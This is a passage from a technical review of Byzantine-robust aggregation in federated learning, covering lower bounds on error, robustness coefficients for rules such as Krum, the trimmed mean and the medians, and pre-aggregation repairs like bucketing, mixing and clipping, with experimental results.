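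No rule is dominant even when the server knows the number of malicious clients. Suppose exactly $f$ clients are malicious, and consider a rule that ignores the last $f$ clients on the server's list and averages the rest. This rule is impractical, but its error is zero if those $f$ clients are the malicious ones. The same is true of a rule that ignores the first $f$ clients, or any other $f$. A dominant rule would have to produce the same output as all of these rules, which is impossible because their outputs differ.

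This argument concerns the error a rule makes on each possible list of updates, but users care about the final model's accuracy under the conditions they expect. An error in one round may cancel out later or leave the model's predictions unchanged. For example, in Li and colleagues' tests on IID CIFAR-10 without attackers, the trimmed mean reached 82% accuracy, the same as plain averaging, even though it discarded honest values in every round. One rule could therefore still have the best final accuracy across a limited set of conditions, but only experiments can show whether one does.

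### A lower breakdown point when clients differ

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much honest clients disagree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe that disagreement with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $L_i(w)$ be the model's error on client $i$'s data, $H$ the set of honest clients and $L_H$ the average of their errors. The clients satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every model $w$,

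$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(w)-\nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is $\zeta^2$ from the previous section. $G$ limits the disagreement at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how quickly the disagreement can grow as the average gradient gets longer.

Earlier theory assumed that the squared disagreement never exceeds a fixed $G^2$, which is false even for fitting a straight line by least squares. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, two honest clients have the gradients $w$ and 0. Each gradient is $w/2$ away from their average, so the squared disagreement is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed $G^2$ once $w$ is large enough. But $w^2/4$ is also the squared length of the average gradient, so the example satisfies the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

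Let $\mu$ be the smallest curvature of $L_H$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the excess error that a training method can guarantee, measured from the minimum of $L_H$. Allouah and colleagues proved that a guarantee for all problems with a given $G$ and $B$ requires

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}.$$

The breakdown point is therefore one half only when $B=0$. The table shows the effect of $B$ in a federation of 20 clients. The last two columns give $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, the factor that multiplies $G^2/8\mu$.

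| $B$ | Breakdown point | Most attackers allowed | Factor, 1 attacker | Factor, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 33% | 6 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 17% | 3 | 0.07 | 1.50 |

With a single attacker, $B$ hardly affects the unavoidable error. With three, that error is seven times as large at $B=2$ as at $B=0$, because three attackers are close to the breakdown point of 17%.

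### Two situations the server cannot tell apart

The proof uses three groups of clients. The first $f$ clients have the error $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w-z\rVert^2$, so their ideal model is $z$. The last $f$ clients have the error $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, so their ideal model is 0. The middle $n-2f$ clients have the error $\frac{1}{2K}\lVert w\rVert^2$ for some large $K$, so their ideal model is also 0, but their error grows only slowly as $w$ moves away from it.

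Either the first group or the last group is malicious, and the malicious clients follow the protocol perfectly, using data they have made up. The server receives the same updates in every round in both cases, so any training method produces the same model in both. But the correct models differ. If the first group is malicious, the correct model is 0. If the last group is malicious, it is

$$\frac{f\alpha}{f\alpha+(n-2f)/K}\;z .$$

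Any model the server produces is at least half this distance from one of the two correct models. Recording each client's past updates does not help, because the malicious clients behave consistently.

The middle group determines how far apart the two correct models are. With 20 clients, $f=3$ and $\alpha=1$, the gap is 18% of the distance to $z$ when $K=1$ and 68% when $K=10$. As the middle clients' preference for 0 weakens, the small group of honest clients with strong preferences has more influence on the correct model.

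The $2+B^2$ comes from the limiting case in which the middle clients' gradients are zero. Among the honest clients, $f$ then have the same gradient $v$ and the other $n-2f$ have zero gradients. Their average is $\frac{f}{n-f}v$, and their mean squared disagreement is $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared length of that average. If $B^2$ is at least $(n-2f)/f$, this case satisfies the dissimilarity condition with $G=0$ however far away $z$ is, so the possible error has no limit. Rearranging $B^2\ge(n-2f)/f$ gives $f/n\ge1/(2+B^2)$. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, the possible error becomes unlimited once $B^2$ reaches 2.

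A particular federation may withstand more attackers than this, since the theorem describes the hardest problems with a given $G$ and $B$. Allouah and colleagues compared the theorem with an experiment in which ten honest clients each held a single MNIST digit and up to nine attackers sent updates with flipped signs. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, each with an extra step to make updates more alike, all failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients, which is the breakdown point for $B^2=2$. The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for the exact limit, because the team could only estimate $G$ and $B$ roughly for this task and another rule might have survived the same attack.

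The attackers in the proof need only make up data. Attackers who can change only labels are weaker, and *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that plain averaging can then have an error of the optimal order. The theorem covers only error on the honest clients' training data, so attackers who can send arbitrary updates may do harm that it does not measure. According to *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025), such attackers can reduce performance on new data more than the most harmful data poisoning can.

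### Rules that come close to the limit

To compare rules with this limit, researchers need a measure of how accurately a rule estimates the honest mean. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced the usual one. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every list of updates and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2,$$

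where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the updates from $S$. The condition covers every such set because any of them could be the honest one. The coefficient $\kappa$ limits the squared error relative to the spread of the honest updates, so smaller is better.

No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ send 1. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients could also be the $f$ that sent 1 and $n-2f$ of those that sent 0. Their mean is then $f/(n-f)$, and their spread is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Returning 0 therefore gives a squared error of $f/(n-2f)$ times the spread.

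The same reasoning applies to the seven clients that sent 0 and the three that sent 10 in the previous section. Any rule with a guarantee against three attackers must return 0 there and ignore the three clients, even if they are honest. Switching to another rule with the same guarantee would not avoid this loss.

Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule eventually brings the excess error down to at most

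$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)},\qquad\text{provided that }\kappa B^2<1 .$$

If $\kappa$ were exactly $f/(n-2f)$, this would be four times the lower bound, with the same breakdown point. They knew of no rule with that coefficient. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives a rule related to centered clipping whose coefficient is $2f/(n-3f)$, about twice the minimum when attackers are few. But the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ then requires $f/n<1/(3+2B^2)$, so for $B=1$ the guarantee holds only below 20% attackers, while the theoretical limit is 33%.

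Several other rules have an error of the optimal order, meaning within a constant factor of the minimum. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (2023) obtains such rules from clustering methods that allow for outliers. But the constant factor can be large. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) gives a coefficient of $56f/(n-2f)$ for Krum preceded by nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that averages each update with those closest to it. With 3 attackers among 20 clients, the coefficient is 12, which is worse than the best proven value for Krum alone.

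### Why the coefficients don't rank the rules

For most rules, researchers know only a range for the smallest valid coefficient. The table gives these ranges for 20 clients and 3 attackers, where no rule can have a coefficient below 0.21.

| Rule | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Gaucher and colleagues' clipping rule | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.21 | 1.56 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=17$ | 0.86 | 3.42 |
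| Coordinate-wise median | 1.13 | 5.90 |
| Geometric median | 1.13 | 5.90 |
| Krum | 1.13 | 7.08 |

The lower figure for Krum and both medians comes from one example. If eleven clients send 0 and nine send 1, all three rules return 0. If the three malicious clients are among the eleven that send 0, the honest mean is 9/17, and the squared error is 1.13 times the honest spread.

The clipping rule's upper figure is below the lower figures for Multi-Krum, Krum and the medians, so its coefficient is smaller than theirs. The other ranges overlap too much for a complete ranking. A smaller published coefficient may reflect a better proof rather than a better rule. Bareilles and colleagues reduced Krum's upper figure from 7.29 to 7.08 without changing Krum, although earlier work had described its analysis as tight. They propose comparing rules by each rule's smallest valid coefficient.

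Even that number would describe only a rule's worst input, which differs from rule to rule. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, the proven upper bound is 4.5 for the trimmed mean and 8.7 for Krum. Yet Krum scored 11 points higher than the trimmed mean in Li and colleagues' test with FedAvg and the large IPM attack. A rule with an optimal worst-case guarantee can still do worse than another such rule on most inputs, and every such rule does worse than plain averaging on some inputs without attackers.

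Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that, for every coefficient $\kappa$ with $\kappa B^2<1$, some rule with that coefficient has an unavoidable error of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. Knowing $\kappa$ alone therefore cannot guarantee a smaller order of error. But they constructed the rule in their proof to make the largest error its coefficient permits in every round, so that the errors build up. A practical rule with the same coefficient may do much better.

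Which rule is optimal also depends on how one measures heterogeneity. *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance of the most unusual honest client, $\zeta_{\max}$, instead of the root-mean-square distance, $\zeta_{\text{mean}}$. Its rule, Momentum Screening, averages only updates that have at least half of all updates within a set radius. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients are attackers, the rule's error is of order $\delta^2\zeta_{\max}^2$, while the optimal error under the usual root-mean-square measure is of order $\delta\zeta_{\text{mean}}^2$.

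Leaving constants aside, Momentum Screening has the better guarantee when the fraction of attackers $\delta$ is at most $(\zeta_{\text{mean}}/\zeta_{\max})^2$. Murata and colleagues measured ratios of $\zeta_{\max}$ to $\zeta_{\text{mean}}$ between about 1 and 3 in their experiments. At a ratio of 3, the guarantee is better only up to 11% attackers. If 19 honest clients have identical gradients and one differs, the ratio is about 4.4 and the limit falls to 5%.

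### Misjudging the number of attackers

Most of these guarantees assume that the server knows $f$. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the server uses an estimate $\hat f$ instead. If $\hat f$ is too low, extreme values can stay in the trimmed mean, and the error can grow without limit. Training can then diverge, even on problems that are otherwise easy.

Too high an estimate has a limited cost. Suppose $\hat f$ clients send 1 and the rest send 0. A rule built to withstand $\hat f$ attackers must return 0. If there are really only $f$ attackers, all among the clients that sent 0, the same calculation as before shows that the coefficient is at least

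$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

Chen and colleagues proved that this lower bound is tight up to a constant factor, using a rule whose coefficient is at most 84 times as large. With 16 clients, 4 of them attackers, the smallest coefficient any rule can guarantee is 0.5 if the number of attackers is estimated correctly and 1.4 if it is estimated as 7.

With no attackers, the minimum worst-case error becomes $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$. This quantifies the argument that no rule dominates, because every rule that protects against attackers must be less accurate than plain averaging on some honest updates. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, showed that this error grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate.

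The coordinate-wise median is equivalent to a trimmed mean that always uses the highest possible estimate, so it has the same drawback even though it doesn't require an estimate. With 20 clients, for example, it averages the middle two values for each parameter, as a trimmed mean does with $\hat f=9$.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using either no attackers or four that sent large random noise. The table shows test accuracy for strong heterogeneity ($\alpha=0.1$) and weak heterogeneity ($\alpha=10$). When the estimated number of attackers is 0, the trimmed mean is the same as plain averaging.

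| Estimate $\hat f$ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | 4 attackers, α = 0.1 | 4 attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers, the model lost 43 points under strong heterogeneity and 50 under weak when the estimate of their number was one too low. It lost 11 and 2 points when the estimate was three too high. The underestimate did so much damage because random noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. For about one parameter in eight, all four malicious values fall on the same side, so removing three values from each end leaves one of them in the average, which was enough to ruin the model.

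With an estimate of four attackers and strong heterogeneity, the model was more accurate when there were four attackers than when there were none. With attackers present, about half of the values the rule removed were malicious. Without attackers, the rule removed eight of the 16 honest values for every parameter.

If there are either four such attackers or none, these figures imply that, under strong heterogeneity, an estimate of 4 is better on average than plain averaging when the chance of an attack is above 28%. Under weak heterogeneity, the threshold is about 3%. A subtler attack would change both thresholds.

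### Effects of momentum, speed and more data

The bound from Allouah and colleagues assumes that each client computes its gradient from all its data. Clients normally use small batches, which adds noise with some variance $\sigma^2$. Ruan and colleagues proved that the squared length of the remaining gradient is then of order

$$\frac{\kappa(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Client momentum removes only the $\sigma^2$ term. The MNIST tests with 17 honest clients are consistent with this. When the clients had similar data but computed each gradient from a single image, momentum made the robust rules almost as accurate as plain averaging. With larger batches and very different data across clients, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules remained less accurate.

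Faster training methods may require more accurate aggregation. Gaucher and colleagues analysed an accelerated method that needs fewer rounds than ordinary gradient descent and ends with an error of the same order. Their guarantee requires $\kappa B^2$ to be below roughly $\sqrt{\mu/L}$ instead of 1, where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of the error surface. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, the limit on $\kappa B^2$ is about ten times lower. They did not prove that every accelerated method needs such a condition.

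In some problems, more data can make the condition on $B$ easier to meet. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies regression in which each client draws a fresh batch of $\tau$ examples every round. In the paper's linear model, the quantity that plays the role of $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, so a large enough batch satisfies $\kappa B^2<1$ for any fixed $\kappa$, as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious.

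This doesn't contradict the lower breakdown point. Toso and colleagues assume that every client's inputs have the same variance in all directions. In the linear case, all clients' error surfaces then have the same curvature, so the difference between any two clients' true gradients is the same at every model. The hard case in the proof by Allouah and colleagues needs some clients with steep error surfaces and others with nearly flat ones. Even under Toso and colleagues' more favourable assumptions, larger batches don't remove the error caused by differences between the clients' ideal models. That error is proportional to $\kappa$ times the average squared distance between those models.

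## Can updates be made more alike before they are aggregated?

The guarantees in the previous section multiply a rule's coefficient $\kappa$ by the spread of the honest updates. A better rule lowers $\kappa$. The server can also reduce the spread by mixing or clipping the updates before it applies a rule, which is called pre-aggregation. The software library from González and colleagues offers four such steps: bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing, clipping at a fixed length and adaptive robust clipping. Clients can also reduce the spread by using momentum. None of these methods can bring the error below the lower bound, but many rules have errors well above it, so there is room for improvement.

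### Averaging random groups

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing in the paper that introduced the mimic attack. The server shuffles the clients, splits them into groups of $s$, averages the updates within each group and passes the averages to a rule such as the median. Each group mixes clients with different data, so the averages are more alike than the original updates. The expected squared distance between the averages of two honest groups is $1/s$ of the expected squared distance between two honest clients' updates.

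Take the example in which seven clients send 0 and three send 10, but suppose one of the seven is malicious and sends −100. The honest mean is 3.33 and the median is 0. With groups of two, one possible shuffle gives these averages:

| Group | Average |
|---|---|
| −100 and 0 | −50 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 |

The attacker has contaminated a whole group, including its honest update. Yet the median of the five averages is 5, which is closer to the honest mean than 0 is. The median is 5 in 8 of every 21 shuffles and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1.90.

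However, bucketing reduces the number of attackers a rule can withstand. With ten clients in five groups, one attacker corrupts one group in five. Three attackers in different groups would control the median, whereas without bucketing it would take five. In general, if a rule withstands just under half of its inputs being malicious, then with groups of $s$ clients it can withstand only a fraction $1/(2s)$ of the clients being malicious in the worst case.

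Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the group size $s$ so that the share of bad groups stays within the inner rule's limit. In their theorem, that limit is half for the two medians and a quarter for Krum. If 20% of clients are attackers, up to 40% of groups of two can be bad, which is within the limit for the medians but not for Krum.

Bucketing takes almost no computation, but its guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles. *Fixing by Mixing* objects that an unlucky shuffle can still ruin a training round.

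### Averaging nearest neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with chosen ones. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}x_{i:j},$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th closest update to $x_i$. The server then applies a rule to $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Mixing keeps all $n$ inputs, so the guarantee still holds for any number of attackers below half. The server has to compare every pair of updates, as it does for Krum, and it needs an estimate of $f$.

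In the ten-client example with $f=1$, each honest client's nine nearest updates are the nine honest ones, so all nine mixed updates become 3.33 and the median equals the honest mean. The attacker does better by sending −9, which is closer to 0 than 10 is. The six honest clients at 0 then include the attacker's update in their averages and leave out one of the 10s. Their mixed updates fall to 1.22, and so does the median.

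Mixing can also lose information from honest clients when nobody attacks. Suppose all ten clients are honest, seven send 0 and three send 10, and the server sets $f=2$. The mixed updates are 1.25 for the seven and 3.75 for the three. Krum and both medians return 1.25 instead of 0, so the minority has some influence. But even the plain average of the mixed updates is 2, below the honest mean of 3.

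If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For Krum and the medians, mixing brings the error down to the optimal order, but with a large constant. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* points out that the bound is an improvement only if the fraction of attackers is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is always less than one ninth. This condition never holds for the trimmed mean's proven coefficient. So the theory doesn't predict the large gains that mixing brought the trimmed mean in experiments, as *Fixing by Mixing* acknowledges.

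### Clipping the longest updates

Clipping at a fixed length can undo a rule's guarantee. If every honest client sends 10 and the limit is 2, the server receives only 2s, although the honest updates agreed perfectly. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, proposed adaptive robust clipping, which sets the limit from the updates themselves. The server computes

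$$k=\Big\lfloor \frac{2f}{n}(n-f)\Big\rfloor$$

and shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest. With 20 clients and 3 attackers, it shortens five updates to the length of the sixth. This requires little more than sorting the updates by length.

Adaptive clipping makes updates more alike only in length. In the ten-client example, it shortens −100 to −10, which raises the plain average from −7 to 2 but leaves the median at 0. The proven coefficient worsens from $\kappa$ to as much as $3\kappa$, but the aggregate can never be longer than the longest honest update.

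Allouah and colleagues used this property to prove that adaptive clipping can beat the general lower bound when honest gradients are small at the start of training. This does not contradict the lower bound, which allows for any starting model. But the theorem requires the fraction of attackers to be extremely close to the breakdown point. For $B=1$, only a federation with more than 2,500 clients could come close enough, so the evidence for adaptive clipping in smaller federations is experimental.

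### Momentum before or after aggregation

Client momentum, as explained earlier, reduces random noise but not the lasting differences between clients' data.

Server momentum acts after the aggregation rule has combined the updates, so it cannot make them more alike. If $a$ is the round's aggregate, the server updates a running sum, $z\leftarrow\beta z+a$, and moves the model along $z$. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that moves the model along $\beta z+a$ instead, which gives the latest aggregate more weight.

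If the rule makes the same error every round, server momentum amplifies both the error and the useful part of the aggregate by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$, or 20 when $\beta=0.95$. It can therefore speed up training, but it can't correct a biased rule. Clients don't need to store anything between rounds, so server momentum suits phones that take part only occasionally.

### The gains first reported

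Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing with groups of two on the non-IID MNIST experiments described earlier. Without attackers, it raised the median's accuracy from 80% to 96%, the geometric median's from 83% to 97% and Krum's from 90% to 93%. Under the mimic attack, with 5 attackers among 25 clients, the median's accuracy rose from 64% to 79%, the geometric median's from 79% to 91% and Krum's from 37% to 53%. Centered clipping's rose only from 92% to 93%.

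Krum probably remained weakest because it still selects a single group. Each honest client held examples of only one or two digits, so a group of two covered at most four of the ten. The test also had more attackers than the theorem for Krum allows. Bucketing scored poorly in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark too, but Krum was again the inner rule, so that result is weak evidence about bucketing with a median.

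*Fixing by Mixing* compared both repairs on MNIST with a severe Dirichlet split ($\alpha=0.1$). Four of the 17 clients were attackers, and the honest clients used momentum. The table shows each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks, where the accuracy for each attack is the best reached during training. Training without attackers reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
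|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Mixing raised every rule's worst-case score, but it did not help against every attack. Under ALIE, the geometric median scored 92% alone, 81% with mixing and 40% with bucketing. Under sign flipping, it scored 91% with bucketing and 86% with mixing.

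The median and the trimmed mean have identical scores with bucketing because in this case they are the same rule. The seventeen clients form nine groups, of which four may be bad, so the trimmed mean drops four values from each end and keeps only the middle one, which is the median.

Allouah and colleagues then added adaptive clipping to mixing. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among 17 clients, again taking the lowest peak accuracy across five attacks.

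| Rule with mixing | α = 0.2 | α = 0.2, clipped | α = 0.075 | α = 0.075, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

With one attacker, adaptive clipping shortens only one update per round, yet it raised accuracy by 16 to 49 points. Accuracy was still roughly 7 to 10 points lower than in training without attackers, which reached 76.5% at $\alpha=0.2$ and 70% at $\alpha=0.075$.

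How much clipping helped depended on the conditions. It made little difference in MNIST tests with mild heterogeneity and few attackers. It gave no benefit when Allouah and colleagues multiplied the model's initial parameters by five, but training from that starting point failed even without attackers. Clipping at a fixed length worked against sign flipping but failed completely against label flipping.

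### Harder tests of mixing

Ergisi and colleagues tested mixing on CIFAR-10 under severe heterogeneity, which *Fixing by Mixing* had not done. They were evaluating their own rule, ProDiGy, and applied mixing before each of five competing rules, with 3 attackers among 10 clients and ten local steps per round. The table shows final accuracy under a version of ALIE tuned to each defence. The non-IID split used $\alpha=0.1$.

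| Defence | IID | IID, client momentum | Non-IID | Non-IID, client momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing + median | 57.8 | 80.6 | 11.7 | 15.9 |
| Mixing + trimmed mean | 57.7 | 80.9 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Mixing + geometric median | 57.5 | 80.8 | 21.0 | 12.1 |
| Mixing + Krum | 54.3 | 79.9 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Mixing + centered clipping | 57.8 | 80.5 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| ProDiGy | 85.0 | 84.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |

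Under ALIE, mixing and client momentum kept every rule near 80% on IID data, but the same combinations scored between 11% and 26% on non-IID data. Mixing followed by Krum or either median did better against very large reversed updates, scoring between 63% and 68% with momentum, while plain averaging fell to 10%. Ergisi and colleagues did not test the five rules without mixing, so their experiment can't show how much of this came from mixing.

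ProDiGy's lead also depends on the attack. In a test with 4 attackers among 20 clients and no momentum, it scored 69% under ALIE, compared with 32% for the trimmed mean with mixing. Under sign flipping, ProDiGy scored 47% and the trimmed mean with mixing scored 54%, though both of these results varied widely between runs.

The truncated-quadratic study tested bucketing and mixing on MNIST with 20 clients and large IPM updates. At moderate heterogeneity ($\rho=0.5$), the rules withstood at least 6 attackers without bucketing but failed with more than 4 when bucketing was added. With mixing, they kept high accuracy even with 9 attackers. When 30% of clients were attackers, mixing helped most rules up to $\rho=0.6$, but they failed above 0.8. When honest clients differ that much, a malicious update can be among an honest client's nearest neighbours.

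### Client and server momentum on non-IID data

In the IID half of the ProDiGy table, client momentum raised the accuracy of the five rules with mixing by 23 to 26 points, while ProDiGy gained nothing. In the non-IID half, it brought no consistent gain. When Ergisi and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST with 6 sign-flipping attackers among 20 clients, it lowered the accuracy of mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean or either median from about 80% to between 66% and 69%.

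Xu and colleagues compared momentum at the clients with momentum at the server, using Krum as the inner rule. Client momentum was more resilient than ordinary server momentum on IID CIFAR-10, but it suffered most on a non-IID split ($\alpha=0.5$). Under sign flipping, one form of momentum scored about 6 points higher at the server than at the clients. Under the mimic attack, their Nesterov method beat the next best by 14 points with 20% attackers and by 10 points with 30%.

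Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to clients' momentum vectors drifting apart. Krum may make it worse. Gradient noise can change which client Krum selects from round to round, and removing that noise may cause Krum to keep selecting the same unrepresentative client.

Server momentum did not always perform best. On non-IID MNIST with 30% attackers, one client-momentum method beat the Nesterov method under sign flipping. Ordinary server momentum lost much of its accuracy under the same attack with 40% attackers. The Nesterov method also failed when its inner aggregation rule failed. In another MNIST test, under ALIE, its accuracy collapsed with Krum, the trimmed mean or Bulyan but was high with centered clipping.

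These results seem to conflict with the Blades tests, where client momentum improved every rule under ALIE and server momentum made every rule worse when 20% of clients were attackers. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. ALIE's malicious updates are hidden within the noise that client momentum removes, and Xu and colleagues did not include ALIE in their non-IID comparison.

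### Why the same repair helps in one test and hurts in another

For bucketing, much depends on the fraction of attackers. The error bound for the geometric median, given earlier, multiplies the distance of the farthest honest update by a factor that grows with the attackers' share. Groups of two reduce typical honest distances by a factor of about 1.4, but they can nearly double that share. For 17 clients, the calculation looks like this:

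| Attackers | Factor without bucketing | Factor with bucketing | Factor with bucketing, divided by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

On this rough estimate, bucketing helps against one or two attackers and hurts against three or more. This fits the geometric median's collapse under ALIE with four attackers. With larger groups, fewer attackers would be needed to reach the limit. The failures in the truncated-quadratic study have a similar cause. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, half of the ten groups contain an attacker in about 52% of shuffles.

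Mixing is also sensitive to the number of attackers. When Ergisi and colleagues increased the number of attackers from 2 to 6 out of 20 clients on non-IID CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the trimmed mean with mixing fell from 53% to 16% under ALIE. This helps explain why mixing looked better in its original MNIST tests, where 24% of clients were attackers, than in the ProDiGy table, where 30% were. The MNIST task was also easier, and *Fixing by Mixing* reported the best accuracy during training instead of the final accuracy.

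The kind of skew seems to matter less for mixing than one might expect. The inner rule still mattered on FEMNIST, where clients differ in handwriting. Under the ALIE attack, mixing with the median, the trimmed mean or Krum reached only 5% or 6% accuracy, while mixing with centered clipping reached 80% without client momentum. With momentum, centered clipping reached only 51%, and its accuracy varied by 32 points between runs.

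### When the choice of rule matters less

The choice of rule matters less when a repair brings all the rules close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Mixing partly did this on MNIST, where it narrowed the range of worst-case scores from 10–58% to 70–79%. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.075$, adding adaptive clipping narrowed the range from 14–41% to 60–63%. With one attacker among 17 clients whose data are very different, someone choosing a defence would gain far more by adding clipping than by switching between those four rules.

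A narrow range can also mean that every rule has failed, as most of the mixed rules did under ALIE on non-IID CIFAR-10. In such conditions, the choice of repair also depends on the attack and the data. Bucketing needs a group size that suits both the inner rule and the number of attackers, and client momentum helps mainly when honest clients differ because of noise rather than lasting differences in their data. Even two repairs together may not be enough. In the example from González and colleagues mentioned earlier, the trimmed mean did poorly against two attacks even after both clipping and mixing. Only 2 of the 12 clients were attackers, though the honest clients' data differed greatly.

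## When is plain averaging the better choice?

Plain averaging uses every honest update in full, so it avoids the accuracy loss that robust rules cause by discarding or shortening honest updates. A robust rule is worth using only if it prevents more damage than it causes. It may not do so when attackers can change only the labels of their data, or when a system has so many clients that attackers rarely take part in a round.

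### Attackers who can change only labels

*Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* considers clients that run the training software correctly on mislabelled data. In its example, users of a well-secured email system mark spam as legitimate to corrupt a shared spam filter. They can mislabel any number of their examples but do not change the examples themselves. Every client has the same number of examples.

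The theorem depends on two distances. The first, $\xi$, is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. The second, $A$, is the largest distance between an attacker's gradient and that average. The theorem assumes that both are finite for every model, that the honest clients' average error has a lower limit, and that the gradient of this error changes smoothly.

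If a fraction $\delta$ of clients are attackers, the plain average gives them a total weight of $\delta$, so it misses the honest mean by at most $\delta A$. A robust rule misses it by at most $C\xi$, where $C$ depends on the rule and on $\delta$. After $T$ rounds of gradient descent with step size $\gamma$, the best guarantees for the squared length of the remaining gradient are

$$\frac{8\Delta}{\gamma T}+10\,\delta^2A^2\ \text{ for averaging,}\qquad \frac{8\Delta}{\gamma T}+10\,C^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust rule,}$$

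where $\Delta$ is the excess error at the start. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains. Averaging therefore has the lower bound in the long run if $A/\xi$ is below $C/\delta$. The table gives these values for one attacker among ten clients. FABA is a rule that repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average of those left.

| Rule | Proven $C$ | Averaging has the lower bound if $A/\xi$ is below |
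|---|---|---|
| Best value any robust rule could have | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| FABA | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 11 |
| Centered clipping, well tuned | 1.55 | 15 |

A smaller upper bound on the error is only a better guarantee, and a robust rule may do much better than its guarantee. The paper's 2025 extension proves that no method that treats all clients alike can guarantee a squared gradient norm below a constant times $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. Averaging matches this order for any fraction of attackers when $A$ is at most about $\xi$. The trimmed mean and FABA also match it when attackers are few, so when both conditions hold, their guarantees differ from averaging's only by constant factors.

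### Why wrong labels can't move an update far

Softmax regression, a simple classifier, shows where the limit on $A$ comes from. Suppose the model gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$ for an image with pixel values $a$ and label $b$. The gradient for the weights of class $k$ is

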